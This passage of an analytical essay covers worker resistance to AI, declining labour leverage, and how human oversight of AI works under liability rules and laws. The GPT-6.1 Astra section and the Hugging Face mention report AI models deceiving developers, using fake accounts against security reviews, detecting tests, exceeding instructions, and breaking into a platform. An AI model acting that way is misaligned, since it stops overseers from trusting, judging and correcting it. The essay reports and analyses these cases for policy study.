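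When managers explained their decisions in these disputes, they talked more about rivals than about savings. Port operators pointed to Rotterdam and Singapore, Politico's managers to technology companies, and Hyundai to its survival. In June 2025 the head of Politico's parent company, Axel Springer, called on staff to use AI in "all areas of work". That instruction is too broad to have been based on measured savings in each area. Such statements fit Dafoe's point about anticipated competition, but a manager would also make them to justify a decision made for other reasons.

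Each of the three likely motives should produce a different pattern of cuts. If firms act on measured savings, they should run trials first, make cuts where the trials succeeded and rarely reverse those cuts. If they imitate one another, cuts should come in waves after a rival's announcement, regardless of the results of a firm's own trials. If investors are pressing for cuts, publicly listed companies should cut more than privately owned ones doing the same work.

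The Australian banks' cuts came close together, which fits imitation. But the banks do similar work and can buy the same software, so they might also have discovered at about the same time that it was good enough. Their high profits weaken the claim that they had to cut jobs to survive, but shareholders may still have wanted higher profits, and a bank may cut costs in good years because it expects worse ones. None of the banks has published the comparisons that would settle the question, and Commonwealth Bank's handling of the 45 jobs gives some reason to doubt that it always makes them carefully.

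### Disputes that nobody hears about

All the workers in these cases had a union before the dispute began. The writers' guild, the dockworkers' union and Hyundai's union could stop production. Politico's journalists already had a contract, and the bank staff had a union that could take their evidence to a tribunal. If a call centre without a union had dismissed 45 people because of the same mistaken forecast, they would probably have left one by one without any reporter asking about call volumes.

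Suppose 1,000 workplaces introduce AI in ways their staff dislike, and 250 of them have a union, roughly the share with employee representation in the European survey by Belloc and colleagues. Workers fight the change at 20 of the unionized workplaces and win something at 10. Anyone following the news would see workers win something in half of all disputes, although they changed the outcome at only 1% of the 1,000 workplaces.

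The Australian Council of Trade Unions told a parliamentary inquiry that employees had little control over how AI entered their workplaces (Sugue, 2026, *Unions urge AI workplace protections in Senate inquiry*). This was a bleaker picture than its affiliates gave when they announced victories, but the council was asking for stronger laws and a regulator to enforce them, so it had a reason to stress workers' weakness. Unions also have a reason to publicise their successes, and much of what outsiders know about the Politico ruling comes from the union that won.

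The quality of the AI affects which disputes workers win. Politico's summaries contained obvious mistakes, and Commonwealth Bank's voice bot had not cut the number of calls, though the bank claimed it had, so in both cases the union could show that management was wrong by its own standards. Workers facing a system that does the job well cannot make that argument. They need a contract or a strike, as the dockworkers did, and these two successes are weak evidence of how such workers would fare.

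Some of workers' influence is also missing from the record. A manager who expects a union to object may drop a plan or add a human check before announcing it, so there is no dispute to report. This probably happens most where unions are strong, so counting these cases would add little to the recorded influence of workers without a union.

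## Whether workers keep any leverage once AI can replace them

The dockworkers who closed American ports in 2024 won concessions because their employers had nobody else to unload the ships. A strike works by withholding labour the employer needs. If AI removes that need, workers could be as angry and well organised as ever and still lose, because production would continue without them. This is a more serious problem for worker resistance than its mixed record so far, since it would affect even the workers who have won before.

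Kulveit and colleagues mention "unions losing leverage because of the presence of AI alternatives" as one way people could lose influence over the economy. This can happen even if an employer never installs the alternative. Suppose a bank pays a clerk $200 a day, and software could do the same work for $120 a day, plus $30 a day in switching costs. The bank then has a reason to switch at any wage above $150. As the software gets cheaper, the most the clerks can safely ask for falls too.

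### A problem for operaismo

Operaisti expected workers to recover from each defeat because every new way of organising production needed a new workforce. If AI can also do whatever work comes next, worker struggle might still explain why employers wanted the machines, but it would no longer be a reason to expect workers to recover.

Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff make a Marxist version of this argument in *Inhuman Power* (2019). They write partly against later thinkers in the operaista tradition, and they see AI, on its current course, as capital's ultimate weapon. Marx held that machines only pass on the value it took to make them, while workers add new value. Many Marxists have inferred that capitalism cannot do without workers. Dyer-Witheford and his co-authors question whether this holds for artificial general intelligence, a system with the full range of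 human mental abilities. They argue that such a system could take over the role of human labour, so capitalism could continue without people. They think only a communist revolution would prevent this.

Kosar (2024), in *Marx, Automation and the Future of Work*, defends the more traditional view that automation and wage labour grow together. Kosar argues that highly automated production in some industries makes labour-intensive production necessary in other industries and countries, so unemployment and employment can rise at the same time. Kosar cites Aaron Benanav, who found that unemployment in several countries rose during crises and later returned to its earlier level.

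That is a reasonable account of past automation, but it assumes that the growing industries will need people. Kosar points out that Marx lived through an enormous expansion of the working class and so had little reason to consider capitalism without workers. His failure to discuss it is weak evidence that it can't happen. The theoretical dispute about value also matters less for strikes than one might expect, because workers can't stop a firm by walking out if it can fill its orders without them, whatever automation does to profits across the economy.

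### How much work AI has taken over

AI companies will probably be among the first to replace their own staff, since they have early access to the best systems and pay their researchers a great deal. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) gives the company's own measurements of how its coding agents affect its research. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), agents finished an estimated 23% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours without human help in March, and 46% in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users.

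These percentages cover only the work that researchers chose to hand over, so an agent that finishes 46% of those tasks has not replaced 46% of a researcher's work. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate. Tests of AI agents tend to use narrow tasks with easily checked results, as *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* points out, while much of research is deciding what to try.

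People have kept more of the work that depends on judgement and ideas, though perhaps not for long. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's researchers criticised the agents' judgement and credited people with the ideas they discussed from one model, GPT-6 Astra. They said OpenAI's Codex agent had helped produce key insights for that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. One researcher had "no confidence" of keeping an edge in ideas. At Anthropic, another leading AI company, the Claude model led 26% of AI research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. Claude "led" a task if it did most of it from a broad instruction while a person supervised.

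OpenAI also asked 101 people what they would give up for three months of access to the best agents. The median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. The question was hypothetical, but a manager who agreed would worry more about losing the software than about a strike by 40% of the team.

Workers' leverage does not necessarily fall in proportion to the share of work that AI can do. Suppose an insurer processes claims in four steps, with 25 people working on each. If AI takes over three steps, the 25 people on the fourth can still stop every claim, and the insurer can afford to pay them more because it has saved 75 wages. But some of the 75 people who lost their jobs may be able to learn the fourth step, and the insurer could then use them to replace strikers long before AI could do the work. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model with a similar pattern, in which wages rise at first,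 then collapse before automation is complete. The model is not a forecast, but it suggests that good pay for the remaining workers would be weak evidence that their leverage will last.

### Jobs that employers never fill

The United States has about 31.9 million white-collar jobs, 1.5 million fewer than it would have if they had kept growing at their pre-pandemic rate. This estimate comes from a November 2026 report by the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group that former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo co-founded. The researchers say the missing workers are people who are "not being hired in the first place" (quoted in Irwin and Brown, 2026, *1m+ missing jobs*). White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

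AI may explain only part of the gap. The researchers note that interest rates rose and that firms had hired unusually many people during the pandemic. Their estimate also assumes that the growth of 2005 to 2019 would otherwise have continued. The evidence on new entrants points more directly to AI. In the year to June 2026, the entry-level share of job postings was 3% to 8% below its recent average in industries that use AI widely, but hardly changed in the economy as a whole. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that initial employment fell by 5 percentage points among new graduates from the most AI-exposed subjects. Their earnings fell by 13%, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors.

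It is hard to organise a strike when an employer cuts jobs by not replacing people who leave. Suppose an office has 300 clerks, 30 of whom leave every year, and the employer stops replacing them. After three years it has 210 clerks and has dismissed nobody. The people it would have hired don't know who they are, have no contract to enforce and cannot join the workplace union. The remaining clerks may have more work, but each still has a job to lose. If they strike in the fourth year, there will be fewer of them, and the employer will already have learned to manage with less of their labour.

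A union can resist this by bargaining over the number of jobs as well as over dismissals. The dockworkers' contract requires a worker for each crane, the screenwriters' contract requires a minimum number of writers, and Hyundai's tentative deal includes 500 new hires. Office workers without a union would have to organise first, while their numbers were shrinking.

Workers may also lose leverage without losing jobs. Edlich and Slok (2026), in *The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market*, compared 321 occupations from 2015 to 2025 and found no detectable effect of AI on employment. But in the occupations that used AI most, real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023. It fell by 10.7% for the lowest-paid quarter of workers and did not change significantly for top earners. Edlich and Slok, who work for the investment firm Apollo, suggest that firms are taking the gains from AI through lower pay instead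 of smaller workforces.

This is what we would expect if employers could use AI as a threat, as in the bank clerk example. But pay at the bottom had risen unusually fast during the pandemic's labour shortages, and some of the later slowdown might have happened without AI. The data also end in 2025, so they don't cover a year in which AI agents became much more capable.

### Fixing rules while employers still need people

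Workers who expect to lose leverage could use it now to win rules that outlast it. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000), the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson make a similar argument about the spread of the vote in the nineteenth century. They argue that elites facing a temporary threat of revolution could not credibly promise to keep sharing their wealth once the threat had passed. Giving people the vote made the promise more believable because it gave them lasting power over taxes and spending.

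Most recent agreements on AI fall short of this because they expire. The dockworkers' and screenwriters' contracts both end in 2030. An employer who expects AI to improve quickly can accept a fairly strict rule if it ends soon enough. The union should be willing to trade some pay now for a longer agreement.

A rule is more likely to last if someone other than the workers enforces it. Britain's factory inspectors could prosecute a mill owner even if the workers did not strike. A law also stays in force until legislators repeal it, while a union has to win its contract again every few years. Employers can still lobby for repeal, and as AI makes them richer they will have more to spend on it.

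Nobody knows how much time workers have before AI can replace them, and this will vary by occupation. OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks in seven months. Work that involves handling unfamiliar objects in unpredictable places may take longer to automate. The operators of numerically controlled machines stayed necessary long after managers had expected them to become button-pushers, but those machines could not learn to correct their own mistakes.

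### Chips, construction, power and transport

AI depends on physical work. People have to make the chips, build and wire the data centres, keep the power on and move the equipment. A few thousand people doing one of these jobs might have more leverage over AI than millions of office workers.

| Workers | What a strike could stop | What limits their leverage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chip makers | The supply of new processors | Stocks of finished chips, factories that already need few operators |
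| Construction workers and electricians | New data centres | Existing data centres keep running, and firms can build elsewhere |
| Power workers | Data centres already in use | Homes and hospitals lose power too, and some data centres have their own generators |
| Dockworkers and drivers | Deliveries of heavy equipment | Chips are small and valuable enough to send by air |

Apart from the power workers, these groups mainly have leverage over how fast AI grows. If electricians stopped work for three months, they could delay new data centres by about that long, but the AI systems that had already taken over office jobs would keep working. The delay could still be valuable if legislators or unions used it to agree on rules.

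Demand for some of these workers should rise. In *Workforce in motion*, a McKinsey report, Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues (2026) expect much of the growth in American employment over the next decade to be in health care, construction and management. They expect jobs to decline in transport and logistics, along with office support and retail. About 85% of the growing jobs require a credential or certification. This makes it harder for displaced office workers to move into them, but it also makes strikers harder to replace, since an employer can't replace the electricians wiring a data centre with laid-off accountants.

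It is less clear that these workers would use their leverage for anyone else. The dockworkers negotiated rules for their own cranes and clerical work. American law also generally bars unions from striking against one company to pressure another, so port workers could not legally refuse to unload a bank's servers in support of its call-centre staff.

These workers may even have reason to side with AI's owners. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) suggests that people who depend on the AI industry for a living could form an "AI-loyalist" bloc with its owners. These people include infrastructure providers and workers in service firms as well as employees of AI companies. An electrician with ten years of well-paid data-centre work ahead might strike for a bigger share of the money, but would have little reason to try to limit how many data centres are built.

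### The staff of AI companies

The people who build AI have unusual leverage because they could slow the development of the systems that may replace everyone else. OpenAI's employees showed that they could act together in November 2023, when the board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and he returned within days. But they had an offer of work at Microsoft, and they were trying to restore the existing leadership, not to slow the company down.

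AI company employees who wanted more caution in 2026 mostly left one at a time. Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could cause human extinction, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter, *AISN #81*. David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, quit soon afterwards and called the company's culture "broken", according to Digital Market Reports. In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, urged others to leave too in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*.

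Public attention to AI risk rose sharply after Coxon's resignation, so people who leave can influence politics. But a resignation puts much less pressure on the employer than a strike, because strikers can offer to return if they get what they want. If only the most cautious people leave, those who remain may also be less inclined to object. Bengio's advice would put direct pressure on a company if a large share of its most valuable researchers left together, or credibly threatened to, and the company could not quickly replace them with new hires or AI.

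Competition between companies limits what even a united workforce can achieve. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and some resigned. Google responded by letting its contract lapse, but the Pentagon continued the programme, and Palantir became one of its main contractors.

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, seems to see a similar limit. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* that in September 2026 Pachocki called for a voluntary slowdown by AI companies and for mandatory safety rules. He has far more influence over OpenAI's research than an ordinary employee, yet he appealed to the whole industry and to governments, possibly because he expected a slowdown at OpenAI alone to achieve little.

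Researchers also lose leverage as the agents become able to do more of the research, because a walkout would then hurt their employer less. OpenAI still describes humans as "central to AI development" (quoted in Udinmwen, 2026, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*). If that stops being true, these researchers will be in the same position as the clerks, and they could get there sooner than the electricians who wire their data centres.

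### Votes that don't depend on work

People also have power as citizens, and a vote counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, citing the sociologist Charles Tilly's argument that governments became more responsive because they relied on their people for taxes and soldiers. Governments that needed educated workers and motivated armies had a reason to build schools and extend political rights.

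The state's use of force is the hardest part of this argument to answer. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who may refuse to fire on a crowd that includes their neighbours. If AI systems did their work, a government could survive without their cooperation, and it might use surveillance to stop protests before they grew. Kulveit and colleagues think politicians might keep winning elections while relying on AI to tell them what laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean, and do not expect elections to disappear first.

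Retired people show that a group can keep political influence without economic leverage. They can't strike, yet politicians in most democracies compete for their votes and are wary of cutting their pensions. But they live among working people who expect to retire one day, under governments that still need those workers, so their example doesn't show that a whole population could do the same.

Norway is a better test of whether a government needs its citizens' money to stay democratic. It was a democracy long before it found large oil reserves in 1969, and it has remained one despite huge oil revenues. This suggests that strong institutions can survive a large new source of state income, and that other oil states may have been damaged partly because their institutions were weak when the money arrived. But Norway's government still relies on its citizens for taxes, labour and military service,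 so it doesn't have the complete independence from them that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

Voters could also use political power to preserve some leverage at work. Gene Sperling, who advised three American presidents on economic policy, wants the government to spend revenue from AI on new jobs in caregiving, education and public services. Irwin and Brown report that he prefers this to relying on cash payments, because workers with several job offers can demand better wages and conditions.

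His plan would help most where the jobs meet a real need. Patients notice at once if a care worker walks out, and other employers may be competing to hire that worker. But a government loses little when someone strikes from a job it created mainly to keep them occupied. Either way, the plan depends on voters continuing to support the spending, so it cannot replace political power that people have already lost.

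### What Jedlička's critique adds

Jedlička, of the Czech Academy of Sciences, argues that accounts of gradual disempowerment leave out collective action. In his view, Kulveit and colleagues describe feedback that makes each loss of influence worse, but ignore feedback that could slow the process and treat people as "relatively static onlookers". He thinks a smooth slide into disempowerment is unlikely because disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance, from the Luddites to the screenwriters. He adds that highly skilled professionals may be better able to organise than workers displaced earlier.

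Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say little about how people would fight back, but they do give reasons to expect strikes and protests to lose their force as AI replaces workers and police. Answering them requires evidence that resistance can still succeed under those conditions. Jedlička mostly shows that people will have motives to resist, but workers' grievances can grow even as they lose leverage. He also concedes that the direct impact of the Luddites and the Swing rioters was often short-lived.

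Jedlička also accepts that the outcomes of major conflicts "remain indeterminate". A suppressed revolt may strengthen the existing order and delay change for decades. He offers no predictive model, and he can imagine the gradual scenario continuing for a long time before unrest interrupts it. Taken alone, this shows that many futures are possible, but not that any future in which people keep their influence is likely.

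Jedlička uses "social singularity" for the point at which people's expectations of advanced AI become powerful enough to redirect its development, perhaps before the AI exists. A prediction of disempowerment could therefore help prevent it. This addresses the problem of replaceability, because people who act on what they expect can strike, organise and change the law while employers and governments still need them. They don't have to be right about what caused every lost job, because what the public blames can matter more politically than the actual cause.

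But early resistance requires people to recognise the danger in time, which is harder when employers leave jobs unfilled instead of dismissing workers. After a mass dismissal, workers know who lost their jobs, when, and which employer dismissed them. A graduate who sends out 200 applications and gets no offer may blame interest rates, a weak degree or bad luck rather than AI.

Jedlička expects Europe, China and the United States to adopt AI at different speeds because they have different institutions. This makes uniform disempowerment less likely in the near term, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that competition will eventually put countries that hold back at a disadvantage. To show that the differences will last, Jedlička would still need to explain how a more cautious country could withstand this competition or persuade its rivals to accept similar limits.

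## What contested deployment means for human oversight of AI

People who still have leverage could use it to keep human oversight of AI, but only if somebody is able to oversee the systems. Operators at Lynn couldn't correct their programs because General Electric's managers kept the controls locked, while operators at Kongsberg corrected theirs on the same types of machine. If firms remove oversight of AI in the same way, someone has decided to do it, and other people can ask what the decision saved and who is harmed by the mistakes. If nobody could follow what a system does, a union that won a reviewer's job would have gained a wage but little oversight.

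Many cases fall in between. A bank that makes 100,000 automated decisions a day may correctly say that its ten reviewers cannot check them all. But the bank also chose the number of reviewers and the pace. A firm that says people can't oversee a system often means that they can't do it at the speed and cost the firm wants, which competition may or may not force on it.

### Who can see, judge, correct and stop a system

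Human oversight combines several abilities, such as setting the system's instructions, and a different person may hold each one. The table compares an NC machine tool with an AI system that decides loan applications.

| | NC machine tool | AI system for loans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| See | The operator watches and hears the cut | Staff see the application and the decision, but perhaps not what led to it |
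| Judge | The operator measures the part within minutes | The bank learns about bad loans months or years later |
| Correct | The operator turns the dials, and edits the program if managers allow it | Staff can reverse one decision, but only engineers can change the system |
| Stop | The operator stops one machine | A senior manager suspends the system in every branch |
| Set instructions | Programmers and planners at the factory | The bank's managers, and the developer that trained the model |

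An operator at Lynn could stop the machine before it crashed, but could not prevent the same crash the next day without access to the program. A loan officer who can reverse a refusal has a similar problem, because the next applicant in the same circumstances will get the same refusal. A firm can therefore truthfully say that a person may overrule its AI system even though nobody on staff can fix it.

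An AI system's behaviour is harder to trace to someone's instructions than a machine tool's. A machine tool followed its tape exactly, mistakes included, so whoever wrote the tape decided what the machine would do. The loan system follows the bank's instructions, but its behaviour also depends on how the developer trained it, and that training may have had effects that neither company intended. The bank can change its instructions, but it usually can't retrain the model. A right to correct the system is therefore incomplete if it applies only to the employer that bought it.

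### Where the comparison with machine tools fails

A machinist could measure the finished part with a gauge that worked independently of the machine. Many AI decisions leave nothing similar to measure. If a bank wrongly refuses a loan to a reliable customer, that customer never has a chance to repay it, so the mistake never appears in the bank's records.

AI can also work too fast for anyone to check everything. Kulveit and colleagues warn that close oversight of AI labour may prove ineffective because of this speed and because the work is likely to be too large and complex. Checking a sample of decisions helps in part. If the bank's system gets one decision in 1,000 wrong, it makes 100 mistakes a day. A reviewer who checks 200 decisions a day and recognises every mistake will find about one every five days. If a fault pushes the error rate up to 5%, the same reviewer will find about ten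 on the first day. A small team can therefore notice when a system starts to go badly wrong, but will miss nearly all the ordinary mistakes.

A flawed AI model can also spread damage more widely than a bad tape. A bad tape spoiled parts in the factories that used it, and each shop's machinists had a chance to notice. If many banks buy the same model, they may all reject the same kind of applicant, who then can't get an independent decision by trying another of those banks.

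Some AI systems also interfere with the evidence people use to judge them. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes tests of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model by Britain's AI Security Institute. In simulations, the model invented identities to deceive software developers and used fake accounts to argue against accurate security reviews. It often appeared to detect that it was in a simulation. The operator of a numerically controlled milling machine could cut a test piece and expect the next one to come out much the same, but a model that can detect a test may behave differently afterwards.

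These differences weaken people's ability to judge an AI system more than their ability to stop it. A manager can suspend a system because complaints have doubled, without knowing why they doubled. Firms can also make decisions easier to reverse, for example by holding large payments for a day or denying an AI agent access to systems it doesn't need. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* relies partly on this kind of limit, with sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) during research and close monitoring when staff use the models. But monitoring thousands of agents requires software, so people have to judge whether that software works.

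### What a reviewer costs and what errors cost

The two techniques from the earlier example can show when oversight is worth its cost. Technique R depends on skilled workers and earns a profit of 50. Technique N needs more expensive equipment but makes workers easy to replace, and it earns 60. Suppose each technique now uses an AI system that could cause an accident, which would cost outsiders 500. A reviewer lowers the chance of an accident from 8% to 2%, and so lowers the expected harm from 40 to 10. The reviewer costs the firm 5.

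| | Profit if the firm pays for none of the harm | Expected profit if it pays for all of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R without a reviewer | 50 | 10 |
| R with a reviewer | 45 | 35 |
| N without a reviewer | 60 | 20 |
| N with a reviewer | 55 | 45 |

A firm that pays for none of the harm profits most from N without a reviewer, although a reviewer would prevent 30 of expected harm at a cost of 5. Under full liability, N with a reviewer becomes the most profitable option. Even under partial liability, hiring the reviewer is worthwhile once the firm expects to pay for more than a sixth of the harm, since a sixth of 30 is 5.

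In this example, liability brings back the reviewer but not R. N still earns 10 more than R because its advantage comes from weaker workers and has nothing to do with accidents. People who want to preserve both skilled jobs and oversight may therefore need a separate rule for each.

They may need only one if good judgement depends on doing the work. Suppose R's skilled workers notice problems as they work, as NC operators did, and so keep the risk at 2% without a separate reviewer. Suppose also that N's reviewer, who has never done the job, only gets the risk down to 4%. A fully liable firm would then earn 40 with R and 35 with N, so it would choose R.

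A common rule can achieve the same result as liability without waiting for an accident. If every firm must employ a reviewer, none can save 5 by dismissing theirs. N costs 140 to run without a reviewer and 145 with one, so competition can no longer push the price below 145. Customers may pay up to 5 more, but no firm loses business to a less careful rival under the same rule.

Liability works badly for the largest disasters. If the firm would go bankrupt after paying 50, it bears only a tenth of the harm, and a reviewer would cost it more than it would save. Victims may also be unable to prove what caused their loss. And if the system is so fast or hard to understand that a reviewer only reduces the risk from 8% to 7.5%, even a fully liable firm would spend 5 on the reviewer to save 2.5. It should then look for a safer system or stop using this one, and a rule requiring a reviewer would mostly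 waste money.

AI companies don't yet know how much of the harm they will have to pay for. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" in the prospectus for its stock-market flotation. OpenAI faces a class action because its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The plaintiffs argue that the agents' autonomy does not excuse OpenAI. In the European Union, new product liability rules explicitly cover software and apply to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Under these rules, people can claim compensation for injury, damaged property and lost data, but not for being wrongly refused a job or loan by an AI system.

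### Laws that give people a say

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, comes closest to listing the parts of oversight. For "high-risk" uses, which include hiring, managing workers and judging creditworthiness, developers must design the system so that people can understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The organisation using it must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act also warns about automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's answer too readily. Employers must inform workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at work.

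Informing workers does not give them a veto. The duties were also due to begin in August 2026, but in May of that year negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. Technical standards that firms needed were late, and industry had complained about the burden.

The Platform Work Directive is narrower but more demanding. It covers people such as delivery riders and drivers who get work through an app. Only a human may decide to suspend or close a worker's account, and the worker can ask for an explanation and a review. Platforms must consult workers' representatives about automated monitoring and decisions, and evaluate the effects of both at least every two years. Staff who oversee these systems must have the authority to overrule them, and the platform may not dismiss or punish staff for doing so.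 A reviewer who fears for their job will overrule the software less often, so this protection may matter as much as the formal authority. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law.

German works councils have stronger rights over some decisions. An employer who wants to introduce technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance needs the council's agreement, or a ruling from a conciliation committee. Since 2021, a council that has to assess an AI system can also bring in an expert at the employer's expense. But these rights mostly protect employees. In 2024 a Hamburg labour court refused to stop staff from using ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer could not see what they typed and so was not monitoring them. The council's right over monitoring technology did not cover whether ChatGPT gave customers good answers.

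Many German workplaces also have no council. Workers can elect one at any plant with at least five permanent employees, but they have to take the initiative. Findeisen and colleagues cite figures from 2015, when 89% of workers in plants with more than 500 employees had a council, compared with 9% in plants with five to 50.

The United States has no comparable federal law. On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord's four layers. Each company should have controls that monitor its models during training and use, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor who assesses whether they work, and an independent board committee that makes sure problems get fixed. The accord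 creates no legal duties, though Trump called it "morally binding".

At first it had no deadlines either. In December, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX agreed to hire their auditors and form their internal teams by the end of the month. They also agreed to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and to "aim" for a first board committee meeting by then. The commitments remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

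The accord therefore improves some people's ability to see and judge, but leaves the decision to stop with the company. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports it to the board committee. Under the accord, neither the auditor nor the government can block a release, and employees and the public have no formal role. If the companies applied the same standards, the accord could work a little like the common rule in the example, since each would know that the others were paying for audits too. But a company can leave without penalty, and developers that didn't sign, including those in China, have made no commitments.

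### OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the press this was because the model had shown high levels of deception and went beyond what people had asked it to do without checking back. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that people had expected the model to be much better at working without human help. The autonomy that made it commercially attractive was thus closely related to its tendency to exceed instructions. Jain said the model had become more persistent, which OpenAI had to balance against unauthorised behaviour.

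Competition does not always force firms to release their most capable system. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra even though its rivals were close behind, it was about to hold its annual developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. The company had also accepted delays in training. It paused some of its work for two weeks after the Hugging Face incident and did not restart one large training run until 28 August. The week before it shelved Astra, it paused training of its most advanced models again, according to Japan Today's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*.

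These delays were short. OpenAI said it would keep using the same base model to build later versions, and its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on 17 November, seven weeks after the announcement. The case shows that a leading company could give up several weeks with its best model, but not that it could have given up a year.

Holding the model back may also have been the profitable choice. Customers might not want an agent that deceives them, OpenAI was already facing a lawsuit, and its president was due at the White House the next day. In terms of the earlier example, the company may have expected to pay for enough of the harm to make caution worthwhile. The decision would still be as useful, but the company would have been able to make it despite competition because releasing the model looked expensive. A harder test would be whether a company holds back a model with a fault that customers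 would never notice.

Other evidence suggests that competition does weaken oversight. The New York Times reported that OpenAI ignored staff's security concerns months before the Hugging Face incident. Duball writes that company emails showed executives calling for faster testing, which then went ahead without proper security checks. Under the April 2025 version of its published policy, OpenAI may also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, although it promises to say so publicly and to keep its own safeguards more protective.

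Companies can feel less pressure to release models quickly when their rivals hold back. Anthropic released a safer version of its model Mythos in June and said it was being "deliberately more conservative", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has joined others in calling for a slowdown. Each leading company loses less by holding back a faulty model if it expects the others to do the same, but the first company to doubt the others has a reason to speed up.

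OpenAI's staff could see and judge GPT-6.1 Astra, and their concerns contributed to the delay, but they did not make the final decision. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal safety group makes recommendations, which the company's leaders can accept or reject, and a board committee oversees those decisions. Jackson thinks the company decided correctly but should not be making such decisions itself, and wants governments to assess models before release. OpenAI and its competitors may be less careful next time.

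### Waymo on California's freeways

California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November 2026, according to Fortune's *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (2026). Several of the cars had entered a stretch closed for construction, and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The officers could see what the car was doing and judge that it was wrong, but they had no easy way to correct it, whereas the state could stop the whole fleet from using freeways.

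Waymo said there were no injuries or collisions. It then paused driverless freeway rides for the second time that year, and did so nationwide, which went further than California's order. A week later it was still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. The company could evidently keep operating without part of its service for a while, although the order might have been much more damaging if it had covered every road.

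International rivalry had little effect on California's power to act. Any company that wants to offer robotaxi rides in Los Angeles, including one based in Shanghai, needs the state's permission. Competitive necessity is weakest for services like this, which a government can regulate where people use them. It is harder for a government to keep out a model that a company runs from another country and anyone can reach over the internet.

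Stopping a system can also cause harm. Waymo says its cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, but that claim covers its driving in general and doesn't establish how safe the cars are on freeways. If they are safer there too, some passengers took a greater risk by switching to a car with a human driver. California may still have been right to insist that the cars obey police and road closures. A regulator has to weigh the accidents it prevents by stopping a system against those the system would have prevented.

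### Whose interests workers protect

Workers may use their influence over AI to protect only themselves. Elected works councillors from blue-collar jobs give high priority to keeping current employees, according to research by Budde and others that Findeisen and colleagues cite. Loan applicants, patients and people in other countries can't vote in works council elections. A bank's works council might accept an unreliable loan system in return for a promise of no dismissals. Staff at an AI company may own shares that gain value when the company releases models sooner.

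This is a good reason not to leave oversight to workers alone, but they can still contribute to it. They often know before anyone outside the firm that a system is failing, as Commonwealth Bank's call-centre staff did. A law could protect employees who report such failures and let a regulator or court that also hears from customers decide what to do about them. Norway's data shop stewards had a similar role in examining new systems, although they answered to a union rather than the public.

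### Reviewers without authority

Protecting a job can also preserve only the appearance of oversight. Suppose a bank has to employ people to approve loan decisions, and gives each of them 400 decisions a day. In an eight-hour day without breaks, that leaves 72 seconds for each one. Most reviewers would soon learn to click "approve", especially if they had to write an explanation whenever they disagreed. The bank could then blame them for any mistakes.

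The dockworkers' rule of one worker for each crane carries this risk, though a crane operator can at least see a container swing the wrong way. A rule about staffing numbers guarantees that somebody is present, but not that they have enough time and information or that managers listen to them.

Outsiders can test whether reviewers have real authority by slipping known mistakes into the work, counting how many the reviewers catch, and checking what happened to people who overruled the system. A low rate of disagreement could mean that the system is good or that the reviewers have given up. If the reviewers catch few of the planted mistakes, the firm should give them more time or better information, or admit that people cannot judge this work and limit what the system may do.

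### Rivals beyond the reach of national law

National rules can also put domestic firms at a disadvantage. In the example, a home firm that must employ a reviewer has costs of 145, while a foreign firm without one can sell for 140.

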